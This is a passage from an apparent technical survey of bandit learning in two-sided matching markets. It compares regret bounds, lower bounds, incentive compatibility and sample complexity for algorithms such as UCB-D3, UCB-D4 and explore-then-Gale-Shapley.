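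Before the players start to learn their preferences, they need to use this signalling to share what they know about the arms' rankings. By the paper's formula, this takes 46,900 rounds with five players and five arms, although Zhang and colleagues suggest ways to shorten it.

They ran simulations of that size for 25 million rounds, with a smallest gap of 0.05. Their algorithm did worse than its competitors at first and better later. Conflict-avoiding UCB sometimes settled on a stable matching that was worse for the players. Another method switched between exploring and committing on a fixed schedule, without any signals, and its regret was still growing linearly at the end. Because the gap was so small, its players kept committing before they could tell their arms apart.

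### Learning without any signals

Players in a large market may not be able to keep to a timetable or agree on a code. *Decentralized, Communication- and Coordination-free Learning in Structured Matching Markets* (Maheshwari, Mazumdar and Sastry, 2022) gives an algorithm in which each player uses only its own matches and rejections and doesn't need to know T.

Each player treats learning how much it likes the arms and learning which ones it can get as separate problems. For the first, it ranks the arms by upper confidence bound. For the second, it keeps a probability of proposing to each arm. It goes down its ranking and, at random according to these probabilities, either proposes to an arm or skips to the next. A match raises that arm's probability, and a rejection lowers it. Because the probabilities keep changing, the player can return to an arm after a rival has stopped exploring it.

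The guarantee covers only α-reducible markets, where no matter which participants leave, some player and arm are each other's favourites among those left. No rival can displace the player in such a pair, so the player eventually settles on that arm. The same reasoning then applies to the remaining participants. Markets where all arms rank the players the same way are α-reducible, but any market with more than one stable matching is not.

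In these markets the bound on regret grows like log T, but its constant factor can be exponential in the number of players. Maheshwari and colleagues attribute the exponential factor to their proof, because regret levelled off quickly in simulations with five players and five arms. It also did so in random markets without the special structure, which their guarantee does not cover.

Etesami and Srikant cover general markets by treating the problem as a game. Each player chooses the probability with which it proposes to each arm, and its payoff is its expected reward. The equilibria in which no player randomises are exactly the stable matchings. With equal numbers on each side and all rewards positive, a player that loses a collision can always do better by proposing to an arm that received no proposals. Once there are no collisions, a player can gain by switching only if it forms a blocking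 pair with the new arm.

Players can therefore use methods designed for learning equilibria. In a standard one, each player gradually shifts probability towards arms that have given high rewards. Regret then grows like log T in markets with a hierarchy of mutual favourites. In other markets, this method is only sure to reach a stable matching if it starts close to a stable matching. Etesami and Srikant give a second algorithm that reaches one from any starting point with probability as close to 1 as desired, but more slowly.

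In *Learning Optimal Stable Matches in Decentralized Markets with Unknown Preferences*, Shah, Ferguson and Marden (2024) go further and give a rule that leads to the player-optimal stable matching, in a probabilistic sense, without communication and for any market structure. But convergence alone doesn't limit how much players lose while they learn, whereas the signalling algorithms do have such a limit.

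### Arms with several places

Many employers and schools can take more than one person. In the simplest many-to-one model, each arm ranks the players individually and accepts its favourites up to its capacity. *Improved Bandits in Many-to-One Matching Markets with Incentive Compatibility* (Kong and Li, 2024) extends explore-then-Gale-Shapley to this setting. The regret bound is still of order K log T/Δ², provided that N is at most K times the smallest capacity of any arm.

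Signalling through collisions is harder when arms have more than one place, because an arm may accept both the sender and the receiver. A player who is always among every arm's favourites is never rejected and so can't receive messages. Zhang and Fang (2024), in *Decentralized Competing Bandits in Many-to-One Matching Markets*, again solve this by letting the players whom nobody can displace settle first. They achieve optimal regret of order log T even though players see only their own results.

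An arm may also care about the combination of players it gets. In one of Kong and Li's examples, an arm ranks p1 last among three individual players, but its favourite pair is p1 and p2. A stable matching still exists if the players are substitutes, meaning that an arm never drops a player because another has become unavailable. Kong and Li give an algorithm for such markets, based on the version of deferred acceptance in which arms propose. Its bound is of order NK log T/Δ², but applies only to pessimal regret because the arms propose.

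### Would a selfish player follow the algorithm?

All these guarantees assume that every player follows the algorithm. An algorithm is incentive compatible if no player can gain by deviating from it while the others follow it. *A Survey on Bandit Learning in Matching Markets* calls incentive compatibility an under-explored question.

The centralised algorithms have an advantage here, because under deferred acceptance the proposing side does best by reporting its preferences truthfully. Liu and colleagues describe centralised UCB as incentive compatible for any preferences. If the other players rank the arms correctly, a player cannot do better than its best stable partner by submitting a false ranking.

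But honest players don't always get their best stable partner under centralised UCB, so a player may still gain by lying. In the example from the previous section, p3 overestimated a1, which left p1 and p2 with their second choices. Suppose p1 pretends for a while that a3 is its favourite. Then p3 gets a1, discovers that it likes a3 better, and stops proposing to a1. p1 loses some reward in those rounds but gets its favourite arm in most later ones. However, p1 would have to know a lot about p3's beliefs to do this on purpose.

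Without a platform, a player who deviates from the algorithm can do more damage. Conflict-avoiding UCB is nearly incentive compatible when all arms rank the players alike. A player can't influence anyone ranked above it, so it can gain only by taking arms that higher-ranked players leave free while they learn. Its total gain is therefore at most of order log T. When the arms' rankings differ, a player can gain an amount proportional to T, as Liu and colleagues show with the following example.

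| | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Player p1 | a1 | a3 | a2 |
| Player p2 | a2 | a1 | a3 |
| Player p3 | a1 | a3 | a2 |
| Arm a1 | p2 | p1 | p3 |
| Arm a2 | p3 | p2 | p1 |
| Arm a3 | p3 | p1 | p2 |

The only stable matching gives p3 its second choice, a3. Player p3 prefers a1, which ranks p3 last, but it can get a1 every third round by exploiting how the other players avoid conflicts.

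| Round | p1 proposes to | p2 proposes to | p3 proposes to |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | a1 | a2 (rejected) | a2 |
| 2 | a1 (rejected) | a1 | a3 |
| 3 | a2 (rejected) | a2 | a1 |

In round 1, p3 takes a2, its least favourite arm, from p2. This sends p2 to a1 in round 2, where it beats p1. In round 3, p1 avoids a1 because it just lost to p2 there, but p2 has gone back to a2. Only p3 proposes to a1, so p3 gets it.

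If p3 values a1, a3 and a2 at 1, 0.4 and 0.3, the trick earns it about 0.57 a round instead of 0.4. Random repeats sometimes disrupt the trick, but with λ = 0.1 p3 still earns at least 0.44 a round. When the trick works, p1 gets a match in only one round out of three.

Explore-then-Gale-Shapley is even easier to exploit. As Kong and Li (2024) point out, a player can keep signalling that it hasn't finished exploring, and everyone then rotates through the arms forever. Suppose a player values three arms at 0.9, 0.6 and 0.3, and its stable partner is the worst of them. Rotation gives it an average of 0.6 a round instead of 0.3, so it gains about 3,000 over 10,000 rounds. The other players never settle, and their regret can grow in proportion to T. A player in the top layer of Zhang and colleagues' algorithm could stall in the same way.

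Kong and Li address this by letting players settle at different times. Each player explores only until it knows its favourite among the arms still available to it, then stays with that arm. An arm becomes unavailable to a player once rivals that the arm prefers have settled on it and filled all its places. If a player's chosen arm becomes unavailable, the player goes back to exploring the arms still available to it. A platform can run this procedure, or the players can run it themselves if they communicate at the end of each phase.

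This raises the regret bound to order N·min(N, K)·C·log T/Δ², where C is the total number of places. In return, no player can improve its final match by lying about which arm it has found to be best, as long as the others are honest. The algorithm doesn't need Δ as an input, and it has low optimal regret.

The guarantee is about the final match, but a player may care more about its total reward. Suppose p1 and p2 both rank the arms a1, a2, a3, while p3 ranks them a2, a1, a3. Arm a1 ranks the players p3, p1, p2, and a2 ranks them p2, p3, p1. If p1 is honest, it settles on a1 and displaces p2. Player p2 then moves to a2 and displaces p3. Player p3 moves to a1 and displaces p1, which ends up with a3.

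If p1 instead claims forever that it is still exploring, p2 settles on a1 and p3 on a2. Arm a1 prefers p1 to p2, so it accepts p1 whenever it is p1's turn to explore a1. In every three rounds, p1 gets a1 once, a3 once, and nothing once. If a1 is worth 0.9 to p1 and a3 is worth 0.3, p1 averages 0.4 a round by stalling and 0.3 by being honest.

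## How small can the loss from learning be?

Kong and Li showed that players can keep their regret to the order of K log T/Δ² in any market. A cleverer algorithm might do better, but only up to a point. Sankararaman, Basu and Sankararaman (2020), in *Dominate or Delete*, studied markets in which all arms rank the players alike. They proved that, in some of these markets, the player ranked i-th must lose at least the order of

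max{(i − 1) log T/Δ², K log T/Δ}.

The first term comes from other players' exploration and the second from the player's own. The result applies to every algorithm whose regret in every market grows more slowly than any positive power of T.

### Paying for other people's exploration

The example for the first term is a market where every player has a different favourite arm, so no two players compete for the same arm once they all know their preferences. Each player ranked above pᵢ values its favourite at 1/2 and every other arm at 1/2 − Δ. Player pᵢ values its favourite, aᵢ, at 1/2 and every other arm at 1/4.

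A second market is identical except that p1 values aᵢ at slightly more than 1/2. There p1 should almost always be matched with aᵢ, but in the first market it almost never should. An algorithm that does well in both has to tell them apart, and it can do so only from the rewards p1 gets from aᵢ. Reducing the chance of a mistake to 1/T takes about log T/Δ² samples, so p1 has to be matched with aᵢ for about that many rounds.

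Every other player ranked above pᵢ has to do the same. An arm holds only one player at a time, so these rounds add up to about (i − 1) log T/Δ². In each of them, pᵢ either collides and gets nothing or plays an arm worth 1/4, so it loses at least 1/4. Sankararaman and colleagues give a lower bound of (i − 1) log T/(16Δ²) on the total loss. For the tenth player, the bound is about 56 log T when Δ is 0.1 and 5,600 log T when Δ is 0.01.

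The players who are exploring lose only Δ a round, so each loses about log T/Δ on aᵢ. Player pᵢ loses far more from the same rounds because its own gap is large. It can't speed up the exploration, since its own experience with aᵢ doesn't show how much p1 likes aᵢ. A platform that pooled the players' observations wouldn't help, because although the theorem is about decentralised algorithms, its proof lets each choice depend on everything any player has seen.

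The second term is the ordinary loss from learning alone, about log T/Δ for each inferior arm, or about K log T/Δ when there are many more arms than players. It requires a market where pᵢ's own gaps are small, while the first term requires one where they are large. The lower bound is therefore the larger of the two terms.

In a related model of wireless networks, two devices that pick the same channel block each other, and the loss per device is only of order log T/Δ. Sankararaman and colleagues attribute the difference to the one-sided collisions in a matching market, where a player that wins an arm doesn't find out that it has blocked someone else.

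### Staying away from higher-ranked players' partners

Players can't get near the lower bound if each runs UCB and treats a rejection as a reward of zero. Suppose both arms prefer p1, which likes a1 much better than a2, while p2 values a1 at 1 and a2 at 0.01. Since p1 nearly always has a1, p2 gets almost nothing from that arm. Player p2 must therefore distinguish an arm that seems to be worth 0 from one worth 0.01, and its loss is of order 100 log T. It would lose much less if it noticed that p1 had taken a1 and stopped trying that arm.

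In UCB-D3, an algorithm by Sankararaman and colleagues, players first find out their ranks from a short series of collisions. They then alternate between learning and signalling, with each learning phase twice as long as the last.

1. **Learning.** Each player runs UCB on its active arms. It ignores rejections when estimating rewards.
2. **Signalling.** Each player keeps proposing to the arm it matched with most often in the phase. The players take turns to try all K arms, and each learns which arms the players above it have chosen by colliding with them.
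3. **Deleting.** In the next phase, each player leaves those arms out of its active set.

A deletion lasts only one phase. If p1 signals the wrong arm, p2 may wrongly avoid its stable partner, which can in turn mislead p3. But p1 never loses a collision, so it eventually signals the right arm every time. From then on p2 deletes the right arm, and the players settle in order of rank.

The top player's regret is of order K log T/Δ, the same as if it were alone. For the other players, the upper bound is of order NK log T/Δ², which is K times the first term of the lower bound. The extra factor of K arises because the proof counts a collision for pᵢ in every round in which a higher-ranked player tries any arm that pᵢ might be using, while the lower bound counts only the rounds in which a rival holds pᵢ's partner.

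### When the arms disagree about the players

UCB-D3 can fail if even one arm ranks the players differently from the others. *Beyond log²(T) Regret for Decentralized Bandits in Matching Markets* (Basu, Sankararaman and Sankararaman, 2021) gives an example in which players p1, p2 and p3 like arms a1, a2 and a3 best, respectively. Arms a1 and a2 rank the players in the order p1, p2, p3, but a3 prefers p3 to p2. In the only stable matching, each player is matched with its favourite arm.

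Player p2 may propose to a3 to get more samples, but p3 is usually proposing to a3 too, and a3 prefers p3. A rejection gives p2 no sample, so p2's optimistic estimate of a3 stays high and p2 keeps proposing. Deleting the partners of higher-ranked players doesn't help, because p3 is supposed to rank below p2. In a simulation of this kind of market, UCB-D3's regret grew linearly.

Basu and colleagues fix this with UCB-D4, an algorithm in which players count their rejections. A player drops an arm for the rest of the phase once the arm has rejected it in a fraction β of the phase's rounds. With three arms, β = 1/6 and a phase of 1,024 rounds, the limit is 171 rejections. If the limit is much lower, a player may drop its stable partner because of a few unlucky collisions. If β is 1/K or more, a player may lose so many rounds to rejections that its stable partner is not the arm it matches with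 most.

The method works in markets with a unique stable matching that remains unique when any of its couples leave. This property is equivalent to the α-condition, which requires an ordering of the players in which each player's partner is its favourite arm once the partners of earlier players have gone. The arms must also have such an ordering, with the roles of players and arms swapped. Here is a small market that satisfies the α-condition.

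| | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Player p1 | a1 | a2 | a3 |
| Player p2 | a1 | a2 | a3 |
| Player p3 | a2 | a3 | a1 |
| Arm a1 | p3 | p1 | p2 |
| Arm a2 | p2 | p1 | p3 |
| Arm a3 | p3 | p1 | p2 |

The stable matching pairs p1 with a1, p2 with a2, and p3 with a3. No player and arm are each other's first choice, so it isn't obvious who can settle first. But p3 can always get a3, which it prefers to a1, so it soon stops trying a1. That leaves a1 free for p1, which settles there and signals this to the others. Player p2 deletes a1 and settles on a2, where it always wins. Finally p3 gives up on a2 and settles on a3.

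The regret bound for UCB-D4 is again of order NK log T/Δ². In simulations with five players and six arms, UCB-D4 did about as well as centralised UCB and better than conflict-avoiding UCB, even though its players saw only their own results.

Basu and colleagues also gave an algorithm for general markets, which explores briefly at the start of each phase and then runs deferred acceptance. Its regret grows slightly faster than log T, but the bound includes a constant that is exponential in 1/Δ². When the algorithm is tuned so that regret grows like log² T, a gap of Δ = 0.5 makes this constant 2^513, which is more than 10^154. The bound for a later algorithm, explore-then-Gale-Shapley, has no exponential term.

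### Spending less time on bad arms

*Optimal Analysis for Bandit Learning in Matching Markets with Serial Dictatorship*, posted in December 2025, removes the extra factor of K when all arms rank the players the same way. Player p1 runs an elimination algorithm on all the arms. Player p2 does the same on every arm except the one p1 is using, p3 avoids the arms p1 and p2 are using, and so on. Players keep each choice for about log T rounds and signal to those ranked below them only when something changes.

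The proof has to account for chain reactions. When p1 tries p2's partner, p2 may move to p3's partner, which forces p3 to move too. The losses add up down the ranking rather than multiplying, because only one player can hold p3's partner in any round, and each such round can be traced to a single player's ordinary exploration.

The other reduction comes from sampling bad arms less often. As in the analysis of centralised UCB, an arm ranked j places below p1's partner is at least jΔ worse, so p1 can rule it out after about log T/(jΔ)² samples. Since 1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … is less than 2, p1 uses at most about 2 log T/Δ² rounds on all the inferior arms combined, however many there are. Explore-then-Gale-Shapley samples every arm equally often, which takes K log T/Δ² rounds.

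The resulting regret is of order N log T/Δ² + K log T/Δ, the same order as the lower bound.

Player pᵢ can do even better if its partner is only its i-th favourite arm, as happens when all players have the same preferences. The part of its bound that grows with T is then only of order K log T/Δ. Only i − 1 players rank above pᵢ, so at least one of its top i arms is always free. If a higher-ranked player tries pᵢ's partner, another arm that pᵢ likes at least as much is therefore available. The first term of the lower bound is therefore largest in markets where players have different favourite arms and all eventually get them.

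Kong, Wang and Li (2024), in *Improved Analysis for Bandit Learning in Matching Markets*, proved that the regret of centralised UCB is also of order N log T/Δ² + K log T/Δ in any market that satisfies the α-condition. The earlier bound was NK log T/Δ². The improvement comes from a new proof for the same algorithm.

### Learning one proposal at a time

In a general market there may be no order in which players can settle. Kong and colleagues handle this with an adaptive version of deferred acceptance, in which players learn only what they need for their next proposal. *A Survey on Bandit Learning in Matching Markets* describes the steps:

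1. Players rotate through the arms and eliminate bad ones. Each player keeps at least N arms, so that everyone can go on rotating without collisions.
2. When every player knows its favourite arm, they run the first round of deferred acceptance.
3. Players whose proposals succeeded stay with their arms. Those that the arms rejected explore until they know their next choice.
4. The players run the next round, and so on until there are no more rejections.

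In the three-player market used earlier to illustrate deferred acceptance, p1 and p2 both like a1 best, and p3 likes a2 best. Arm a1 rejects p2, so p2 has to find out whether it prefers a2 or a3. Arm a2 prefers p2 to p3, so p2 takes a2 from p3 whenever it tries that arm. Once p2 has settled on a2, p3 has to compare a1 with a3, and takes a1 from p1 while doing so. But p1 never has to find out whether it prefers a2 or a3.

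Players drop most of the K arms early, which adds about K log T/Δ to the regret. The rest comes from players interfering with each other while they compare their leading arms. Each step can cause about N log T/Δ² collisions, and there can be up to N steps in the proof. Optimal stable regret is therefore of order N² log T/Δ² + K log T/Δ.

The table compares these bounds for ten players, 1,000 arms and Δ = 0.1. It ignores constants and treats Δ as the same number in every bound.

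| Result | Markets covered | Order | Multiple of log T |
|---|---|---|---|
| UCB-D3 and UCB-D4 | Shared ranking; α-condition | NK/Δ² | 1,000,000 |
| Explore-then-Gale-Shapley | All | K/Δ² | 100,000 |
| Adaptive Gale-Shapley | All | N²/Δ² + K/Δ | 20,000 |
| Elimination in order of rank | Shared ranking | N/Δ² + K/Δ | 11,000 |
| Centralised UCB | α-condition | N/Δ² + K/Δ | 11,000 |
| Lower bound, tenth player | Shared ranking | max{(N − 1)/Δ², K/Δ} | 10,000 |

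Adaptive Gale-Shapley is within a factor of about two of the lower bound here because there are few players. With 100 players, its figure rises to 1,010,000, while explore-then-Gale-Shapley stays at 100,000. As a rough rule, the adaptive bound is better when N² is less than K.

Even the smaller figures are large. Over a million rounds, log T is about 14, so 11,000 log T is about 150,000. The proof for elimination in order of rank has a constant of at least 32, which raises the bound to nearly five million. If rewards are between 0 and 1, a player can lose at most one million over those rounds.

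### Four definitions of Δ

The papers also define Δ differently, which is a problem for the comparison above. The following market has two players and four arms, and every arm prefers p1. The numbers are mean rewards.

| | a1 | a2 | a3 | a4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Player p1 | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.49 | 0.1 |
| Player p2 | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.4 | 0.399 |

Player p1's stable partner is a1, and p2's is a2. The survey lists four definitions of Δ, and each takes the smallest gap over all players.

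| Gaps considered | Results that use it | Δ here | 1/Δ² |
|---|---|---|---|
| Between a player's partner and the next arm down | Lower bound, UCB-D3, UCB-D4 | 0.4 | 6.25 |
| Between arms from the top of the list to the one just below the partner | Adaptive Gale-Shapley | 0.1 | 100 |
| Between a player's top N + 1 arms | Explore-then-Gale-Shapley | 0.01 | 10,000 |
| Between any two arms | Elimination in order of rank | 0.001 | 1,000,000 |

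These values reverse the ranking of the algorithms. Ignoring constants again, UCB-D3 has a bound of 50 log T, adaptive Gale-Shapley 440 log T, and explore-then-Gale-Shapley 40,000 log T. Elimination in order of rank, which had the best bound before, now has a bound of about two million log T.

Some of these differences are real. Under explore-then-Gale-Shapley, everyone has to wait until p1 can tell a2 from a3, even though p1 will get a1 anyway. But elimination in order of rank does much better than its bound of two million log T. Player p1 interferes with p2 only when p1 tries a2, and the proof shows that p1 rules out a2 after about 200 log T samples. The near-tie between a3 and a4 doesn't hurt p2, who can quickly reject both in favour of a2. The near-tie affects the bound only because the last step of the proof replaces all the individual gaps with the smallest one.

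The choice of definition matters more as the number of arms grows. If 1,000 arms all have mean rewards between 0 and 1, two of those means must be within about 0.001 of each other, so the example with Δ = 0.1 is impossible under the strictest definition. With Δ = 0.001 and ten players, N/Δ² + K/Δ is 11 million instead of 11,000.

Researchers have defined Δ in other ways for other kinds of market. *Bandit Learning in Matching Markets with Indifference* (Kong, 2025) allows ties and uses the smallest nonzero gap. *Bandit in Contextual Matching Markets* (Lin, Mauras and colleagues, 2026) studies arms whose observable features change from round to round, so the smallest gap changes too. Its definition lets the smallest gap fall below Δ in about log T/Δ² of the T rounds, which is roughly how long learning takes anyway.

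### The remaining gap

Neither adaptive Gale-Shapley nor explore-then-Gale-Shapley meets the lower bound for general markets. The gap can be large when N is close to the square root of K. With 32 players, 1,000 arms and Δ = 0.01 under every definition, both algorithms have bounds of about 10 million log T, while the lower bound for the last player is 310,000 log T.

The survey lists this as an open problem, and the December 2025 paper leaves general markets to future work. It isn't clear which bound can be improved. The lower bound comes from markets where all arms rank the players the same way, and learning may be harder when their rankings differ. The factor of N² in the upper bound assumes that every step of deferred acceptance causes as many collisions as possible, so the survey suggests looking for an algorithm that causes fewer. The December 2025 paper suggests letting players take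 turns as leader, with the leader choosing first which arms to explore.

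## How much of each preference ranking has to be learned?

The algorithms described so far try to keep losses low while players learn. In pure exploration problems, only the final matching matters, not the rewards earned along the way. For example, a company might give new staff short trial placements before assigning them to permanent jobs. The goal is to find a stable matching as quickly as possible, with at most a small probability δ of being wrong. Sample complexity measures how long this takes.

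Low regret doesn't guarantee that a matching is stable. *Putting Gale & Shapley to Work* (Hosseini, Roy and Zhang, 2024) illustrates this with the following market.

| | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Player p1 | a1 | a2 | a3 |
| Player p2 | a2 | a1 | a3 |
| Player p3 | a1 | a2 | a3 |
| Arm a1 | p2 | p3 | p1 |
| Arm a2 | p1 | p3 | p2 |
| Arm a3 | p1 | p2 | p3 |

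The only stable matching is p1 with a2, p2 with a1, and p3 with a3. Suppose the platform instead matches p1 with a1 and p2 with a2, and leaves p3 with a3. Then p1 and p2 have their favourite arms and p3 has its stable partner, so no player has any cumulative loss. But p3 and a1 would both rather be matched with each other.

### The cost of learning everything

One approach is to learn everyone's full ranking and then run deferred acceptance. *Probably Correct Optimal Stable Matching under Two-Sided Uncertainty* (Athanasopoulos, George and Dimitrakakis, 2026) works out how much sampling this takes when both sides have to learn. Each match gives the player and the arm separate noisy rewards, and the platform sees both. It samples every pair about 8 log(2NK/δ)/Δ² times, where Δ is the smallest gap between any two options for anyone on either side. Going through all the pairs once takes max{N,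 K} rounds, because nobody can be in two pairs in the same round.

Suppose there are two players and two arms, both players prefer a1, and both arms prefer p1. Player p1 and arm a1 have strong preferences, with a gap of 0.5, while p2 and a2 are nearly indifferent, with a gap of 0.01. If δ = 0.1, learning all four rankings takes about 701,000 rounds.

Nearly all of that time is unnecessary. Since p1 and a1 are each other's favourites, every stable matching pairs them, which leaves player p2 and arm a2 with each other whatever they prefer. The platform only has to learn the preferences of p1 and a1, which takes 282 rounds by the same formula with a gap of 0.5.

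Deferred acceptance shows which comparisons can matter in general. A player never proposes to an arm it likes less than its final partner, so it doesn't have to order those arms. An arm ends up with the best player that proposed to it, so any player it likes better never proposed, and it doesn't have to order those players either. Each player therefore only needs to know the order of the arms from its favourite down to its partner, and that the rest are worse. Each arm only needs to know the order of the players from its partner down, and that the rest are better. Explore-then-Gale-Shapley often requires more, since every player has to order its top N arms.

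Even these lists can contain more information than the platform needs. For example, in the two-by-two market, p2 is matched with its second choice but doesn't have to know that it prefers a1.

### Stable or optimal whatever is still unknown

A partial ranking contains only the comparisons a participant has settled so far. A completion is any full ranking that agrees with it. If a player knows only that it prefers a1 to a3, its partial ranking has three completions, because a2 could go first, second or last.

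A matching is super-stable if it is stable under every completion of everyone's partial rankings. It is a pervasive stable matching if it is the player-optimal stable matching under every completion. Every pervasive stable matching is super-stable, but Athanasopoulos and colleagues use another two-by-two market to show that not every super-stable matching is pervasive. Arm a1 prefers p1, arm a2 prefers p2, and both arms know this. The players know nothing about their own preferences, so there are four possible combinations of player rankings.

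| p1's favourite | p2's favourite | Player-optimal stable matching |
|---|---|---|
| a1 | a1 | p1 with a1, p2 with a2 |
| a1 | a2 | p1 with a1, p2 with a2 |
| a2 | a1 | p1 with a2, p2 with a1 |
| a2 | a2 | p1 with a1, p2 with a2 |

Matching p1 with a1 and p2 with a2 gives both arms their favourite player, so it is stable in all four cases and therefore super-stable. But it isn't pervasive, because in the third case both players would do better by swapping arms, and the swapped matching is also stable.

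If p1 learns that it prefers a1, only the first two cases remain. The matching is player-optimal in both, so it is pervasive, and p2 does not have to learn its preference. If the third case is the true one, p1 learns that it prefers a2. That leaves the third and fourth cases, which have different player-optimal matchings, so p2 has to learn its preference too.

A platform that accepts any stable matching could stop before either player has learned anything, but in the third case both players would then get their second choice. The pessimal guarantees discussed earlier have the same weakness.

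### The admissible gap

The smallest gap in the market is a poor measure of difficulty if the platform can ignore the comparison it comes from. Athanasopoulos and colleagues replace it with the admissible gap. Every set of correct partial rankings that has a pervasive stable matching has a smallest gap among its comparisons, and the admissible gap is the largest of these smallest gaps. It is the gap in the hardest comparison the platform has to make if it picks the easiest set of comparisons that is enough to identify a stable matching.

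In the first two-by-two market above, the admissible gap is 0.5 and the smallest gap is 0.01. The difference is also large in the market used earlier to compare definitions of Δ, where two players face four arms that are all known to prefer p1. Player p1 has to know that a1 is its favourite, which involves a gap of 0.4. Player p2 has to know that a2 is better than a3 and a4, and the smaller of those gaps is also 0.4. It doesn't have to compare a1 with a2, since p1 will take a1. The admissible gap is therefore 0.4, while the smallest gap between any two arms is 0.001.

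The admissible gap is at least as large as the smallest gap and can equal it. A platform can't calculate the admissible gap in advance, because it depends on preferences people have yet to learn. Athanasopoulos and colleagues therefore use it to analyse an algorithm that doesn't need its value as an input.

### Stopping as soon as the answer is clear

Their algorithm repeats four steps.

1. **Sample.** The platform matches every active pair once. At the start all pairs are active. It arranges them into as few rounds as possible, and the number of rounds equals the number of active pairs that the busiest participant belongs to.
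2. **Compare.** After t passes, each estimate has a margin of √(2 log(8NKt²/δ)/t) on either side. When two of a participant's intervals no longer overlap, the platform records which option is better.
3. **Eliminate.** A participant needs no more samples of an option once its interval is separate from those of all its other active options. A pair stops being active when neither member needs more samples of the other.
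4. **Check.** The platform looks for a pervasive stable matching under the recorded comparisons. If it finds one, it stops and names that matching.

Unlike the elimination algorithms described earlier, this one drops options once it has placed them in the ranking, so it can drop a participant's favourite as well as bad options. The last step is practical because Rastegari and colleagues found a polynomial-time method in 2014 that doesn't require the platform to go through all the completions.

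The margins are wide enough that, with probability at least 1 − δ, every true mean stays inside its interval throughout. In that case, every recorded comparison is correct, so the true rankings are one of the possible completions. A matching that is optimal under all completions is therefore optimal under the true preferences.

In the market with strong preferences for p1 and a1, the intervals that matter are then certain to separate within about 2,770 passes, or 5,540 rounds. A platform that knew the gap of 0.5 would need only 282 rounds, roughly a twentieth as many. If the platform had to wait for full rankings, the near-ties of 0.01 would raise the guarantee to about 12 million passes. The model rules out exact ties because their intervals would never separate.

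In general, the bound on the number of rounds is of order max{N, K} log(NK/(δΔ))/Δ², where Δ is the admissible gap. The bound can be smaller because the platform drops some pairs before it stops.

Athanasopoulos and colleagues tested the algorithm on random markets with up to 20 participants on each side. Neighbouring options in a ranking differed by between 0.2 and 1, and δ was 0.1. All the methods found the right matching in every run, which suggests that the margins are wider than necessary. The new algorithm needed far fewer rounds than uniform sampling or waiting for full rankings. Elimination and early stopping both helped, and with 20 participants on each side, elimination alone did better than early stopping alone.

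They also tried dropping more pairs as soon as the platform had found a super-stable matching. For example, a player no longer has to rank the arms it knows are worse than its partner in that matching, because its best stable partner can't be among them. This removed many pairs but saved hardly any rounds, because the busiest participant sets the length of each pass and usually had nearly as many active pairs as before.

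The algorithm can also keep regret low if the platform sets δ to 1/T and repeats the chosen matching until round T. Regret here is the number of rounds in which the matching isn't the player-optimal one. In simulations with 20 players and 20 arms, where only the players had to learn, the algorithm had lower regret than Kong and Li's 2024 algorithm, in which players settle at different times. Athanasopoulos and colleagues expect Kong and Li's algorithm to do better in some markets where players rarely have to go back to exploring.

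### How few rounds could be enough?

The lower bound on sample complexity uses the same idea as the lower bounds on regret. An algorithm that is reliable in all markets has to collect enough evidence to rule out every market with a different player-optimal stable matching. The best plan divides its rounds between matchings so that evidence against the market that is hardest to rule out builds up as fast as possible. If c is the amount of this evidence per round under that plan, any reliable algorithm needs at least log(1/(2.4δ))/c rounds on average.

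Finding c is hard because the number of possible matchings grows quickly with the size of the market. Standard algorithms that achieve the best rate for a single learner would have to find c repeatedly, so Athanasopoulos and colleagues couldn't adapt them directly. *Optimal Algorithms for Bandit Learning in Matching Markets* (2025) also looks for an algorithm that is quick to compute and matches the lower bound as δ approaches zero.

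The bound is easier to work out when all players rank the arms alike, all arms rank the players alike, and there are equal numbers of each. The stable matching then pairs p1 with a1, p2 with a2, and so on. Player pᵢ has to know that aᵢ is better than every arm below it, and arm aᵢ has to know that pᵢ is better than every player below it. They need no other comparisons. With 20 participants on each side, the total is 380 comparisons, out of 7,600 in the full rankings.

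Suppose also that neighbouring options differ by Δ for everyone and the noise is normal with a standard deviation of one. Options further apart in a ranking are much quicker to compare, so the lower bound stays below about 9 log(1/(2.4δ))/Δ² rounds, however large the market is. The upper bound for the elimination algorithm grows in proportion to N, because the algorithm keeps sampling an option until it can distinguish that option from its nearest neighbour. Either the algorithm uses more rounds than necessary in large markets of this kind, or one of the two bounds is loose.

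### Letting the informed side propose

If the arms already know their preferences, the platform can save samples by letting them propose. In Hosseini and colleagues' algorithm, each arm proposes to its favourite player that hasn't yet rejected it. A player with only one offer accepts it without sampling, while a player with two offers samples both arms until their confidence intervals separate, then keeps the better one and rejects the other.

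In the three-player market at the start of this section, a1 proposes to p2, while a2 and a3 both propose to p1. Player p1 samples a2 and a3, and keeps a2. Arm a3 then proposes to p2, which samples a1 and a3, and keeps a1. Finally, a3 proposes to p3, which has no other offer. The players have sampled four of the nine pairs, and p3 has learned nothing, but the result is the market's only stable matching.

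Hosseini and colleagues call the four pairs the envy set. It contains every player-arm pair in which the arm prefers that player to its current partner. If a player has any such arms, the set also includes the player's pair with its current partner. A matching is stable exactly when every player prefers its partner to the other arms it is paired with in the envy set, so only these comparisons need checking.

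If E is the number of pairs in the envy set, the algorithm needs on the order of E log(1/δ)/Δ² samples, up to smaller logarithmic factors. Sampling every pair equally takes NK log(1/δ)/Δ². These are total samples across all pairs, while Athanasopoulos and colleagues count rounds. A round can produce up to N samples, so halving the number of samples doesn't necessarily halve the number of rounds.

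The saving depends on how much the arms compete. If there are as many players as arms and every arm has a different favourite, the envy set is empty and no player needs to sample any arm. But with ten players and 1,000 arms, 990 arms end up unmatched, each after proposing to all ten players. The envy set then contains at least 9,900 of the 10,000 pairs, so the algorithm saves at most 1 per cent.

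When the arms propose, players also get their worst stable partners. In the three-player market used at the beginning to explain deferred acceptance, each arm has a different favourite, so the algorithm finishes without any samples but leaves p1 and p3 with their last choices.

When there is only one stable matching, the players lose nothing by letting the arms propose, and arm-proposing deferred acceptance may even be more reliable. Hosseini and colleagues prove that, in markets that satisfy the α-condition, it finds the stable matching whenever the player-proposing version does with the same estimates. It can also succeed when the player-proposing version fails. Suppose a1 prefers p1, a2 prefers p2, and both players really prefer a1. If p1 wrongly believes that it prefers a2, player-proposing deferred acceptance matches p1 with a2 and p2 with a1. This is unstable because p1 and a1 would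 both rather be matched with each other. If the arms propose, each player receives only one proposal, so p1 never has to compare the arms and its mistake has no effect.

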